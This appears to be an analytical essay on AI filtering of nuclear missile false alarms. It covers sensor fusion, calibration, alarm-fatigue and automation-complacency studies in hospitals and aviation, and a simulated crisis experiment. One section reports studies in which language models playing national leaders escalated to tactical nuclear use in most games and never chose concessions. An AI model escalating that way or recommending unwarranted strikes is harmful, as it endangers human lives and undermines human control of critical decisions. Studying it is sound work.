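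Inputs unlike the training data cause a related problem. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) describes military AI that performs extremely well on data similar to its training set but falters in edge cases and new environments. A standard classifier divides its confidence among the categories its developers gave it. If those are missile, aircraft and ordinary background, it has to assign a sunlit cloud to one of them, and it may do so with high confidence even though it has never processed anything like it.

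Developers can add a second program that flags unfamiliar inputs. This would have helped Petrov in 1983 by signaling that he shouldn't rely on the score. He could not have used it to tell whether the missiles were real, because a real nuclear attack would also have differed from everything the software had processed before, except perhaps the simulations.

These gaps make it impossible to verify what the score means. A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the event happens, so that about 94 of every 100 warnings scored at 94% are real. The official Nazir and Imtiaz imagine reads that a launch is 94% probable, but neither the official nor the people who built the software can know whether that score is calibrated.

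Peacetime operation can test part of a filter's performance. Every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so engineers can count how often the software raises a false alarm. As a rule of thumb, if a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, engineers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. They would therefore need about 30,000 quiet periods without a false alarm to show that the filter's false alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000 periods, and about 300 attacks, all detected, to show that it misses fewer than 1% of attacks.

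*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that testers of defense AI may be unable to complete their evaluations because they cannot test every uncommon scenario. Even an impressive score on thousands of simulated attacks would only measure how well the software recognizes simulations. The peacetime false alarm rate also might not hold in a crisis, when both sides move forces, hold exercises and perhaps jam each other's sensors.

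### One score from several sensors

An AI could avoid depending on one sensor by combining data from several, which engineers call *fusion*. Richter and Tom write in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that fusion limits the damage from noise in any one sensor, keeps the system working if one sensor fails, and speeds up detection. But they warn that a combined verdict can weaken dual phenomenology.

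Suppose the satellite data raise the odds of an attack by a factor of 10,000, and the radar data lower them by a factor of 100. The combined score is a 100-fold increase in the odds, the same as if each sensor had raised them by a factor of 10. In the first case the sensors contradict each other and one of them may be broken, while in the second they agree and the evidence is moderate. An officer who sees only the combined score cannot tell these cases apart, and would lose the kind of clue that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

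Fusion software also has to account for what each sensor can detect at a given moment. In 1983, a program that counted the Soviet radars' empty screens as evidence against an attack would have output the right answer for a bad reason, because the radars could not yet have detected missiles from Montana.

Richter and Tom mention a way to keep the cross-check, in which a separate algorithm assesses each type of sensor and officers can compare the results. This would give up some of the speed and sensitivity of fusion. The two algorithms could still make the same mistake if their developers trained both on the same simulations.

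### The case for using AI

Software can run the same check on every message at any hour. On June 3, 1980, about three minutes passed between the first false display at SAC and NORAD's report that no sensor had detected anything. A program with access to both the warning and the sensor data could have shown the lack of detections next to the warning in under a second, perhaps before anyone sent bomber crews to their aircraft.

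Software can also check more sources than a duty officer has time to. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) expect AI to reduce false positives and confirm real threats sooner by combining different kinds of sensor data. American decision-support systems already compare missile tracks with intelligence databases to judge whether an alert is genuine.

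In the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials make a broader case for AI. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear weapons policy at the State Department and the White House, said AI "has to be throughout" the American command system and would greatly benefit early warning. He wanted the ban to cover the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official at the National Security Council, argued that combining data even a few minutes faster would matter to a president. He also said that nuclear-armed countries have worked to build systems that do not depend on one person refusing to turn a key, which is close to the system view.

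Earlier detection usually means more sensitive sensors, but John Stengel of the defense company Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET that sensors produce more false tracks as they improve. He considers machine learning critical for helping people cope with the false tracks.

The historical cases are better evidence for more cross-checking than for AI. Conventional software could have compared the sensor data in 1979 and 1980, or looked up the notice in 1995. The case for machine learning is stronger when the task is to distinguish a faint missile plume from sunlight, because the rules are hard to write down and developers have real examples of both.

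### What is publicly known about AI in missile warning

The most concrete public example is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, software that Northrop was developing for the American satellites that detect missile launches. According to C4ISRNET, Northrop trained it on real-world data and aimed to deliver it in early 2025. The software compares each track with profiles of known missiles, using characteristics such as speed, shape and altitude. If a track does not fit, the software marks it as doubtful but still shows it to the operator. It would presumably not mark a track like the Norwegian rocket's as doubtful, since that track fitted the profile of a Trident.

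Other evidence about the United States is less specific. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* states that simpler forms of AI are already used in early-warning sensors, among other areas, but does not describe them. Space Operations Command announced that a missile-warning squadron in Colorado had accepted new data-processing software on September 23, 2025, to improve speed and accuracy. Such a system could run AI, but the new software alone is not evidence that it does.

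Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the military is already integrating advanced AI into nuclear command. They cite, among other evidence, agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic have with the US nuclear weapons laboratories or the agencies that oversee them. By their description, the agreements cover research and model testing, so we can learn little from them about missile warning. The primer also reports that the American warning system issues an alert only when at least two independent types of sensor detect the threat, and that automated algorithms already combine and assess the data.

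Official policy allows AI in missile warning, with conditions. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes a 2025 statement in which US Strategic Command promises a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" seems to cover missile warning, but the passage does not specify what that human must be able to see. Under a defense law for 2025, AI also should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards.

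China is building the satellites and radars that warning requires, and Gebara (2026), a US official, told Congress that Chinese policy is shifting toward launch on warning. Richter and Tom found Chinese military researchers working on AI that combines data from several sensors to recognize ballistic missiles, and analysts who hope AI will separate real alarms from false ones. They conclude that China probably lacks dual phenomenology safeguards, which require two kinds of sensor to agree. They infer this from published research and concede that no outsider can assess it with high confidence. Because papers on combining sensor data show only what researchers were studying, the military may still require that agreement.

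Several researchers at the Chinese air force's Early Warning Academy have written about what causes false alarms in infrared satellites, and a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper used the alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. But a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, cited by Richter and Tom, found that the writers were mainly concerned with missed attacks. Developers with that priority would set a filter to let through more of the doubtful alarms.

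The available evidence on Russia concerns the decision to launch more than the sorting of warnings. Vaddi and McGuire discussed Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a Soviet-era system for retaliating if an attack destroys the leadership. McGuire called Russia the only country with an automated system for such decisions, and attributed the system to distrust of the people in the chain of command. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists Russia as one of seven nuclear-armed states that have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Neither fact shows whether an AI processes data from Russian satellites and radars before an officer sees it.

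### Language models in simulated crises

Nazir and Imtiaz support their warning about AI with an experiment from early 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

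At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, but a rule that occasionally replaced a move with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents, turned those choices into all-out war. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

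Time limits seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. If the deadline explains much of it, that would be a concern for any system that recommends responses to a missile warning, because it would always face a deadline.

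This research covered 21 games between three models that newer ones have since replaced, and a side could win by gaining territory. That evidence is too weak to support Nazir and Imtiaz's claim that it "proved" AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo. The games also tested decisions about escalation, not the checking of alarms. The accident rule came closest to a false alarm, because a model was shown its opponent's escalation but not told that it was unintended. But the escalation had really happened in the game, and the model had no second sensor to consult, whereas Petrov had to decide whether there were any missiles at all. Northrop's software, which sorts tracks by their physical characteristics, also does a different job from a language model playing a president.

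Jensen and colleagues found much lower rates of nuclear use than Payne did. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked each question five times. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers about escalation, and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. The two results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different models and Payne's played long contests against an opponent instead of answering single questions. Neither result shows how often AI models in general choose nuclear weapons.

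The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows random variation, and the designers of an alarm filter could turn that setting down. Their benchmark, like Payne's games, does not test whether models check alarms, because its listed answers did not include asking for more information.

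## Do many false alarms wear out human attention?

The overload view assumes that a long run of false alarms makes people worse at judging the next alarm, and that removing the false alarms restores their judgment. Researchers have good evidence that people answer unreliable alarms more slowly or less often, though not in every workplace. They have much less evidence that people's judgment recovers.

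### Alarms in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored every monitor alarm for 461 adults in intensive care at a San Francisco hospital. According to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, the monitors on its 77 beds generated more than 2.5 million alarms in a month, which is over 1,000 per bed per day. Drew's team checked 12,671 heart rhythm alarms against the signals that triggered them. Nurses had reason to doubt every type, since accuracy ranged from 3.3% for ventricular bradycardia, a type of slow heartbeat, to 68.7% for ventricular fibrillation, which needs immediate treatment.

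Other counts are similar. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports about 820 alarms per intensive-care patient per day, rising to 1,503, and *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* reports 950 to 987.

Most of these alarms may not be false in the ordinary sense. In the count that *Coping strategies* cites, 70.8% of alarms were valid and only 15.3% were false. Yet *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms are *actionable*, meaning that staff should intervene within a set time to stop the patient getting worse. The figures come from different studies, but together they suggest that many alarms are set off by a real change that needs no treatment, such as a dip in oxygen that corrects itself within seconds. A more accurate sensor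 would not remove those alarms. To do that, nurses would have to set wider limits for each patient, or software would have to filter out the changes that don't matter.

Staff seem to respond more slowly when there are more alarms, mainly to the less urgent ones. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical alarms, which sound when a monitor loses its signal, for example because an electrode has come loose. Staff confirmed severe alarms, such as those for a stopped heart, after a median of 11 seconds, and milder ones after 132 seconds.

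An extra 128 alarms per hour added one second to the response to a severe alarm, but about 5 extra alarms added a second to the response to a milder one. If staff had simply stopped listening, they would have been slow to answer both kinds. Technical alarms alone rose from about 100 an hour at 5 a.m. to 350 in the afternoon. If the same relationship holds over that range, the busiest hours add about 2 seconds for severe alarms and about 50 seconds for milder ones.

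The interviews in the same study were more negative. One nurse compared the alarms to "the boy who cried wolf", and staff disagreed about whether the noise delayed their responses to serious alarms. Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were true, so they measured the effect of noise in general rather than of false alarms. The hours with the most alarms probably also had the most patients, and the extra work may explain some of the delay. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites earlier research in which the number of false and nuisance alarms affected how quickly staff responded.

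The FDA has reported 566 alarm-related patient deaths, according to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*. But "alarm-related" could cover an alarm that staff ignored, one they had switched off, or one that never sounded, so the figure doesn't show how many patients died because a nurse was worn out.

### What happens when hospitals remove alarms

Hospitals can remove many alarms without AI. In studies that Johansson and colleagues cite, hospitals reduced heart-related alarms by 9% to 50% by adjusting thresholds and preparing patients' skin so that the electrodes worked properly. But testing the overload view requires measuring how staff responded to the remaining alarms, or what happened to the patients.

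*Effectiveness of application of a manual* did measure the staff's responses. It counted a response as effective if a nurse checked the type of alarm, interpreted the patient's signs, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Silencing or ignoring the alarm did not count. After nurses received a manual on managing alarms, effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, so more than half were still ineffective. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, nurses who used a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits and canceled unnecessary measurements more often than a control group did. Their responses also became faster, although that result compares them only with their own earlier performance.

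*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* similarly found that training in alarm management reduced both false alarms and nurses' fatigue. An August 2026 review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, found that programs combining several measures were associated with fewer non-actionable alarms and safer monitoring. These results are encouraging for the overload view, but the programs also taught or reminded nurses to handle alarms well, so they cannot show that reducing the noise alone would have improved nurses' judgment. The results are also hard to compare because, as Michels and colleagues point out, researchers have no agreed definition of alarm fatigue.

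*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) is the best recent trial, and it measured harm to patients. The alarms came from pads that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets out of a bed or chair. Earlier research had found that 52% of these alarms were false, and that a nurse outside the room took 65 seconds on average to respond. The researchers randomly assigned 18 hospital wards in Melbourne to either reduce or eliminate their use of the alarms, starting in different months.

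A committee of managers and clinicians decided in advance that the alarms would be worth their cost only if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 bed-days.

| Compared with usual alarm use | Estimated change in falls per 1,000 bed-days | Largest increase the data allow (one-sided 95% limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced use | +0.22 | 2.00, just inside the committee's limit |
| No alarms | +0.90 | 3.68 |

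Cutting back on alarms therefore only just met the committee's standard, and the trial could not show whether eliminating them was safe. Patients slept better on wards that had been told to eliminate alarms. But the wards often missed their targets. Those assigned to have no alarms met that target in 29 of 45 ward-months. Staff on wards that cut back also more often placed patients where they could be seen from outside the room, which may have prevented some falls.

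Falls did not clearly decline when alarm noise was reduced, as they might have if the noise had been impairing the nurses' attention. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, and Pu and colleagues did not report whether nurses answered the remaining alarms faster. The trial supports removing alarms that achieve little, but it does not show that less noise restores nurses' judgment.

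### Pilots who checked first

A ground-proximity warning system warns pilots to pull up when their airplane is about to hit the ground. Early versions sounded needless warnings on as many as 1 in 10 approaches. *Safety Recommendation(s) A-81-19 and -20*, a 1981 letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, linked those needless warnings to slow reactions by pilots.

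In 1978, a Boeing 727 descending near Pensacola, Florida, received a warning that lasted nine seconds. The pilot barely changed course, and the flight engineer switched the warning off because he mistakenly thought he had been ordered to. The airplane hit the water. In 1980, another 727 received a warning five seconds before it struck a mountain ridge on Tenerife. Its pilot applied full thrust and reversed the turn but did not climb, although climbing would have cleared the ridge. Because the Tenerife pilot reacted, that crash is weaker evidence of disbelief than the Florida crash.

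Pilots normally respond to a critical warning in 1 to 4 seconds, but Boeing found that they took 5 to 15 seconds or longer to respond to this one. Boeing thought that crews had learned from the false warnings to check their instruments before acting. It also thought that pilots needed time to grasp that they were about to crash, because most warnings came while a controller was guiding the airplane by radar.

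The NTSB recommended that pilots who could not instantly see that they were clear of the ground should apply full thrust and climb at once. It thought pilots had no time to analyze this warning, although it did not generally like automatic reactions in the cockpit. The reasoning resembles SAC's in 1980, because a needless climb, like a needless engine start, usually does little harm and is easy to reverse.

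The NTSB believed that better designs had almost eliminated the nuisance warnings by then. But according to FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots*, British regulators found seven times as many false and nuisance warnings as genuine ones in 2005 and 2006, and other research found that pilots often delayed their reactions. Later data look better. *À la Mode* (Darby, 2012) reports an analysis of more than 18 million flights with an improved system, in which the most common response time was two seconds. The recordings stopped ten seconds after each alert, so that figure excludes anyone who reacted later or not at all.

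### Answering as often as the alarm is true

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms interrupted them. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the same rate as the alarms were true, so they answered about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered nearly all of them or nearly none.

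Matching is a poor strategy for someone with no other information. Suppose 25% of alarms are true and a person answers 25% of all alarms at random. The person correctly answers 6.25% of all alarms (25% of 25%) and correctly ignores 56.25% (75% of 75%), so they are right 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time but would miss every real event, so someone for whom misses are very harmful does better to answer every alarm. At the 1% reliability in the opening example, a person who matched at random would answer one alarm in 100 and miss 99% of the real events.

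Ignoring bad alarms leaves more attention for other work. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots flew a simulated course while an alerting system warned them of nearby traffic. As the system gave more false alerts, the students obeyed it less and flew the course better, so judging by their flying alone could make the false alerts seem helpful.

Trained people with a good view of the situation may behave differently. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the cry-wolf effect among working controllers. They used radar tracks to examine 497 alerts at five American facilities, each warning that two airplanes might come too close. They determined whether each alert was true, whether either airplane changed course, and how long the controller took to respond.

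Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true ones or respond to them late, nor did their airplanes come too close together more often. Wickens and colleagues concluded that there appeared to be no cry-wolf effect. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, because they could see on their own screens that the airplanes were converging.

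This is strong evidence against the idea that false alarms always wear people out. But more than half of these alerts were true, so the finding may not apply where real events are much rarer, and a comparison of only five facilities could miss a small effect. In one West African control center, 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). Two true alerts are too few to measure how well controllers there respond to them.

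Other American data show how hard it is to interpret a lack of response. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at high-altitude control centers were nuisances. But they based the estimate partly on how often controllers responded, so it could have included useful alerts that tired controllers had ignored.

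### Guam, 1997

On August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, was approaching Guam at night in rain when it descended too early and hit a hill a few miles short of the runway. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to *Boeing 747-300*, a summary by the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control.

The FAA's radar on Guam had a program that warned controllers when an airplane was flying too low. It originally covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. The *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) records that in 1993 staff prepared a new setting to eliminate numerous nuisance alerts. The setting limited the warnings to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles from the radar, which contained less than 4% of the original area and was nowhere near the airport.

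The change took effect in February 1995. The FAA intended it to be temporary, but it was still in force two and a half years later. Inspectors noted it in July 1995 but required no correction because no policy covered it. It did not appear in the next inspection report, in April 1997. Similarly, security teams often leave exceptions to their detection rules in place after the exceptions are no longer needed.

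FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) reports the NTSB's conclusion that, without the software restriction, the warning would have sounded about 64 seconds before impact, early enough for the radar controller to call the tower, the tower to radio the crew, and the crew to climb. The NTSB named the restriction as a contributing factor but put the main blame on the crew. The captain was tired and had prepared badly for the landing. When the airplane's own ground-proximity system called out its altitude, the first officer correctly called for them to abandon the landing, but the captain did not react properly.

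A controller who had heard years of nuisance alerts might have ignored the real one, though the NTSB thought the warning would probably have alerted him. The FAA could also have reduced false alerts without silencing the warning. Within 17 days of the crash, it had adjusted the software to do this and restored the warning over the full area. Controllers then received about 18 nuisance alerts a day, which is few by hospital standards.

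The old setting removed warnings based on an airplane's location, without assessing whether the airplane was in danger. A filter that assessed each warning separately would probably have dropped fewer real ones. But controllers had no chance to doubt the old setting's result for flight 801, because no warning appeared on the screen it controlled.

Airlines now face a similar choice because of GPS spoofing, in which someone broadcasts fake satellite-navigation signals. Tong and Churchill's *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (2024) describes an American Airlines captain who heard "pull up!" over Pakistan at 32,000 feet, far above any terrain. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* reports that such false warnings are becoming more common near war zones. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), an aviation group, advises crews to turn off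 the terrain-warning system's look-ahead warnings at cruising altitude if their procedures allow it.

That advice is sensible at 32,000 feet, where the crew can immediately tell from the altimeter that the alarm is false. The danger comes later, near the ground, if the crew forgets to turn the warnings back on or has learned to disbelieve them. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup called the number of false alerts "astounding" and also found that the system may not work correctly after spoofing, even once the GPS signal has returned.

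### When the real event is rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated baggage for target objects. When they reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. In breast screening, the cancer rate is only about 0.1%, according to the same paper.

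There are two main explanations, and both may be true. One is that people demand more evidence before they report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people find fewer of them but also raise fewer false alarms. Psychologists separate a person's ability from this kind of caution with a measure called *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

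*H* is the share of targets the person reports, and *F* is the share of harmless items the person reports. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A *d′* of zero means the person cannot tell targets from harmless items.

Suppose a screener finds 95% of weapons and wrongly stops 10% of harmless bags, which gives a *d′* of about 2.9. If the screener becomes stricter about what counts as a weapon, with no loss of ability (the same *d′*), they might find only 80% of weapons and wrongly stop about 2% of harmless bags. Among 10,000 bags with 100 weapons, the screener would then make about 200 mistakes instead of 995, but miss 20 weapons instead of 5. A screener who wants to make as few mistakes as possible will make this change, even though the employer probably cares much more about missed weapons than wrongly stopped bags.

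The other explanation is that people stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements* reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects when targets are rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes both a stricter standard and a shorter search. Only the stricter standard can be a form of doubt, because a screener has to look at an object to doubt that it is a weapon.

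The effect is hard to remove. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people missed fewer targets when known targets were inserted and they got feedback after each answer. But the benefit depended on how often the inserted targets matched the kind people were looking for, which would be a problem for events that nobody can predict. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people screen the images.

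This gives the overload view some support. In the worked example with independent errors, the filter raises the share of real alarms among those the person sees from 1% to 8.6%. If the prevalence effect applies to alarms, that person should miss fewer real ones. But only about 1 in 1,800 of the alarms the filter drops is real, so anyone who checks a sample of them is doing the kind of search that people do worst. In peacetime missile warning, a filter could not raise the share of real alarms above zero, because there are none.

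### Doubtful or just unresponsive?

Two nurses can act on the same share of alarms but differ greatly in how well they tell real alarms from false ones. Suppose each receives 1,000 alarms, 100 of them real, and acts on 100. The first looks at the patient's heart trace before deciding, and acts on 90 real alarms and 10 false ones. The second acts on every tenth alarm, whatever it is for, and so acts on about 10 real alarms and 90 false ones. Both act on 10% of alarms, the same share that are real, but *d′*, which measures the ability to tell real alarms from false ones, is about 3.6 for the first nurse and zero for the second.

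Only the first nurse was skeptical in the sense used here, because she or he withheld belief until other evidence was available. A fatigued person may believe the alarm just as little but does not look for other evidence. The Swedish nurse described this fatigue, saying that after enough false alarms "you think it is nothing when the alarm goes off." Some of that nurse's colleagues described a skeptical approach instead, combining the monitor's readings with what they knew about the patient.

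By this standard, the pilots in Boeing's data who checked their instruments before pulling up were skeptical, which was dangerous because checking took more time than they had. The controllers in the study by Wickens and colleagues had an advantage because they were already checking continuously when the alert sounded.

Skeptical and worn-out people both reject false alarms, but Brown feared that a worn-out officer would also ignore a real attack. To tell skepticism from fatigue, researchers need to know how people responded to each alarm and whether it was real. Wickens and colleagues had both kinds of data for the controllers. In the hospitals, Drew and colleagues identified the true alarms among thousands, while Johansson and colleagues timed responses to a different set of alarms.

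## Does a filter that is usually right stop people from checking?

Laboratory experiments since the early 1990s have found that people who are busy with other work check a consistently reliable machine less often and miss many of its mistakes. These experiments are the best evidence for the erosion view. But the effect depends on what else people have to do, and in some recent experiments military personnel trusted AI too little.

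Checking less is not always a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong in a given case, *L* the harm avoided by catching the error, and *c* the cost of looking. If looking always reveals the error, it is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*

As a filter improves, *p* falls and fewer checks are worth making. In the worked example with independent errors, about 1 in 1,800 of the alarms the filter drops is real. If checking a dropped alarm takes a minute, checking all of them makes sense only if catching one real event is worth more than 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours, of someone's time. A person is complacent if they check less than this rule requires.

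Most people learn from experience how often to check, which works poorly when errors are rare. Someone who looked at 20 dropped alarms a day would find a real one about every 90 days. On almost all of those days, the checks would seem like a waste of time.

### Steady reliability and competing work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and the researchers measured how well participants caught the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's detection rate was constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

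After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so steadiness may explain the result as much as accuracy does. Later research tested accuracy more directly. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

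People caught the failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the routine was. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention.

Reliability alone did not stop people from checking, which complicates the erosion view. This result also gives some support to the overload view, since a filter that lightened people's work might help them keep checking, but only if managers left the saved time free. The sessions lasted only half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could effectively watch an uneventful display, so they cannot show what happens during a night shift in a bunker.

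### An aid that helped overall

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared people who had an automated aid with people who did the same work without one. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events.

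For half the students, a program announced the events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the program sometimes made mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right. The program failed to announce six events, and on six other occasions it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
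| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 | |

Students without the aid almost never missed the six unannounced events, so the events were easy to notice. Students with the aid missed about 40% of them. They also followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, although the correct information was visible on the same screen, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions.

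The aid still improved the total score. With it, people gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and a little over two fewer on the events it did not announce. If an unannounced event mattered more than about five times as much as an ordinary one, the aid did more harm than good, even before counting the wrong instructions. An evaluation that reported only overall accuracy would not have shown this.

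The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy. It correctly announced 94% of events, but they guessed about 81% on average. Overestimating the aid therefore does not explain why they failed to check, so telling operators the true error rate might not make them check more.

Students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). But either could have caused the other, because a student who looked at the gauges would discover more of the wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

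The overload view predicts that people will make good use of the attention they save. Skitka's experiment showed little sign of that. Students with the aid steered no more accurately than those without it and found the work just as difficult.

### Obeying an alarm and trusting a silence

Meyer distinguishes compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on when it does not). This distinction implies that compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance on the share of silences in which nothing is wrong, the *negative predictive value*.

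Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep these two judgments separate. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. A quarter of the students worked without an aid, and the others had a voice alert that was perfect, prone to false alarms, or prone to misses. Each faulty alert made 32 errors, and the researchers told the students which kind to expect.

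| | No alert | Perfect | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that were true | | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Share of silences with nothing wrong | | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Seconds to respond to a failure after a true alarm | 0.91 (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

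Misses affected only how much students trusted the alert when it was silent. Students whose alert was prone to misses watched the gauge closely and caught 95% of the failures the alert missed. When the alert did sound, they responded as fast as students with a perfect alert.

Students whose alert was prone to false alarms took four times as long to respond to true alarms as students with a perfect alert, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted 35% of the false alarms, and they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alert.

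This alert never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alert sounded, but they seem to have kept checking the gauge anyway. Their average tracking error before any alarm was 243 units, compared with 131 or less for students with a perfect alert or none. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are noticeable enough to damage a person's trust in the whole system.

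If this also works in reverse, a filter that removes false alarms will make people quicker to obey the remaining alarms and more willing to trust a silence. Quicker obedience is usually welcome, but the extra trust is less justified because the filter also drops some real alarms, which makes silence less reliable. In the worked example, the chance of a real event when the reading is silent rises from about one in a million to six in a million, which is still tiny.

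The students' alert missed 80% of the failures, and they knew it would miss some, so their success at catching misses does not show that people would catch the rare misses of a good filter. Skitka's students, whose aid failed much less often, overlooked far more of what it missed.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

An undergraduate thesis tested how people decide, as Petrov had to, whether to believe a machine that reports an attack when the other evidence does not point to one. It put 113 people through five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, participants had 1 minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, but the student running the experiment controlled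 what it said.

After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI's assessments had all been sound for one group, but for another it had once given an unreasonably high risk in a calm situation. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest much danger, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a preemptive strike.

| AI's record in the first four crises | Participants who launched in the fifth | Share |
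|---|---|---|
| Always right | 11 of 35 | 31.4% |
| Wrong once | 4 of 44 | 9.1% |
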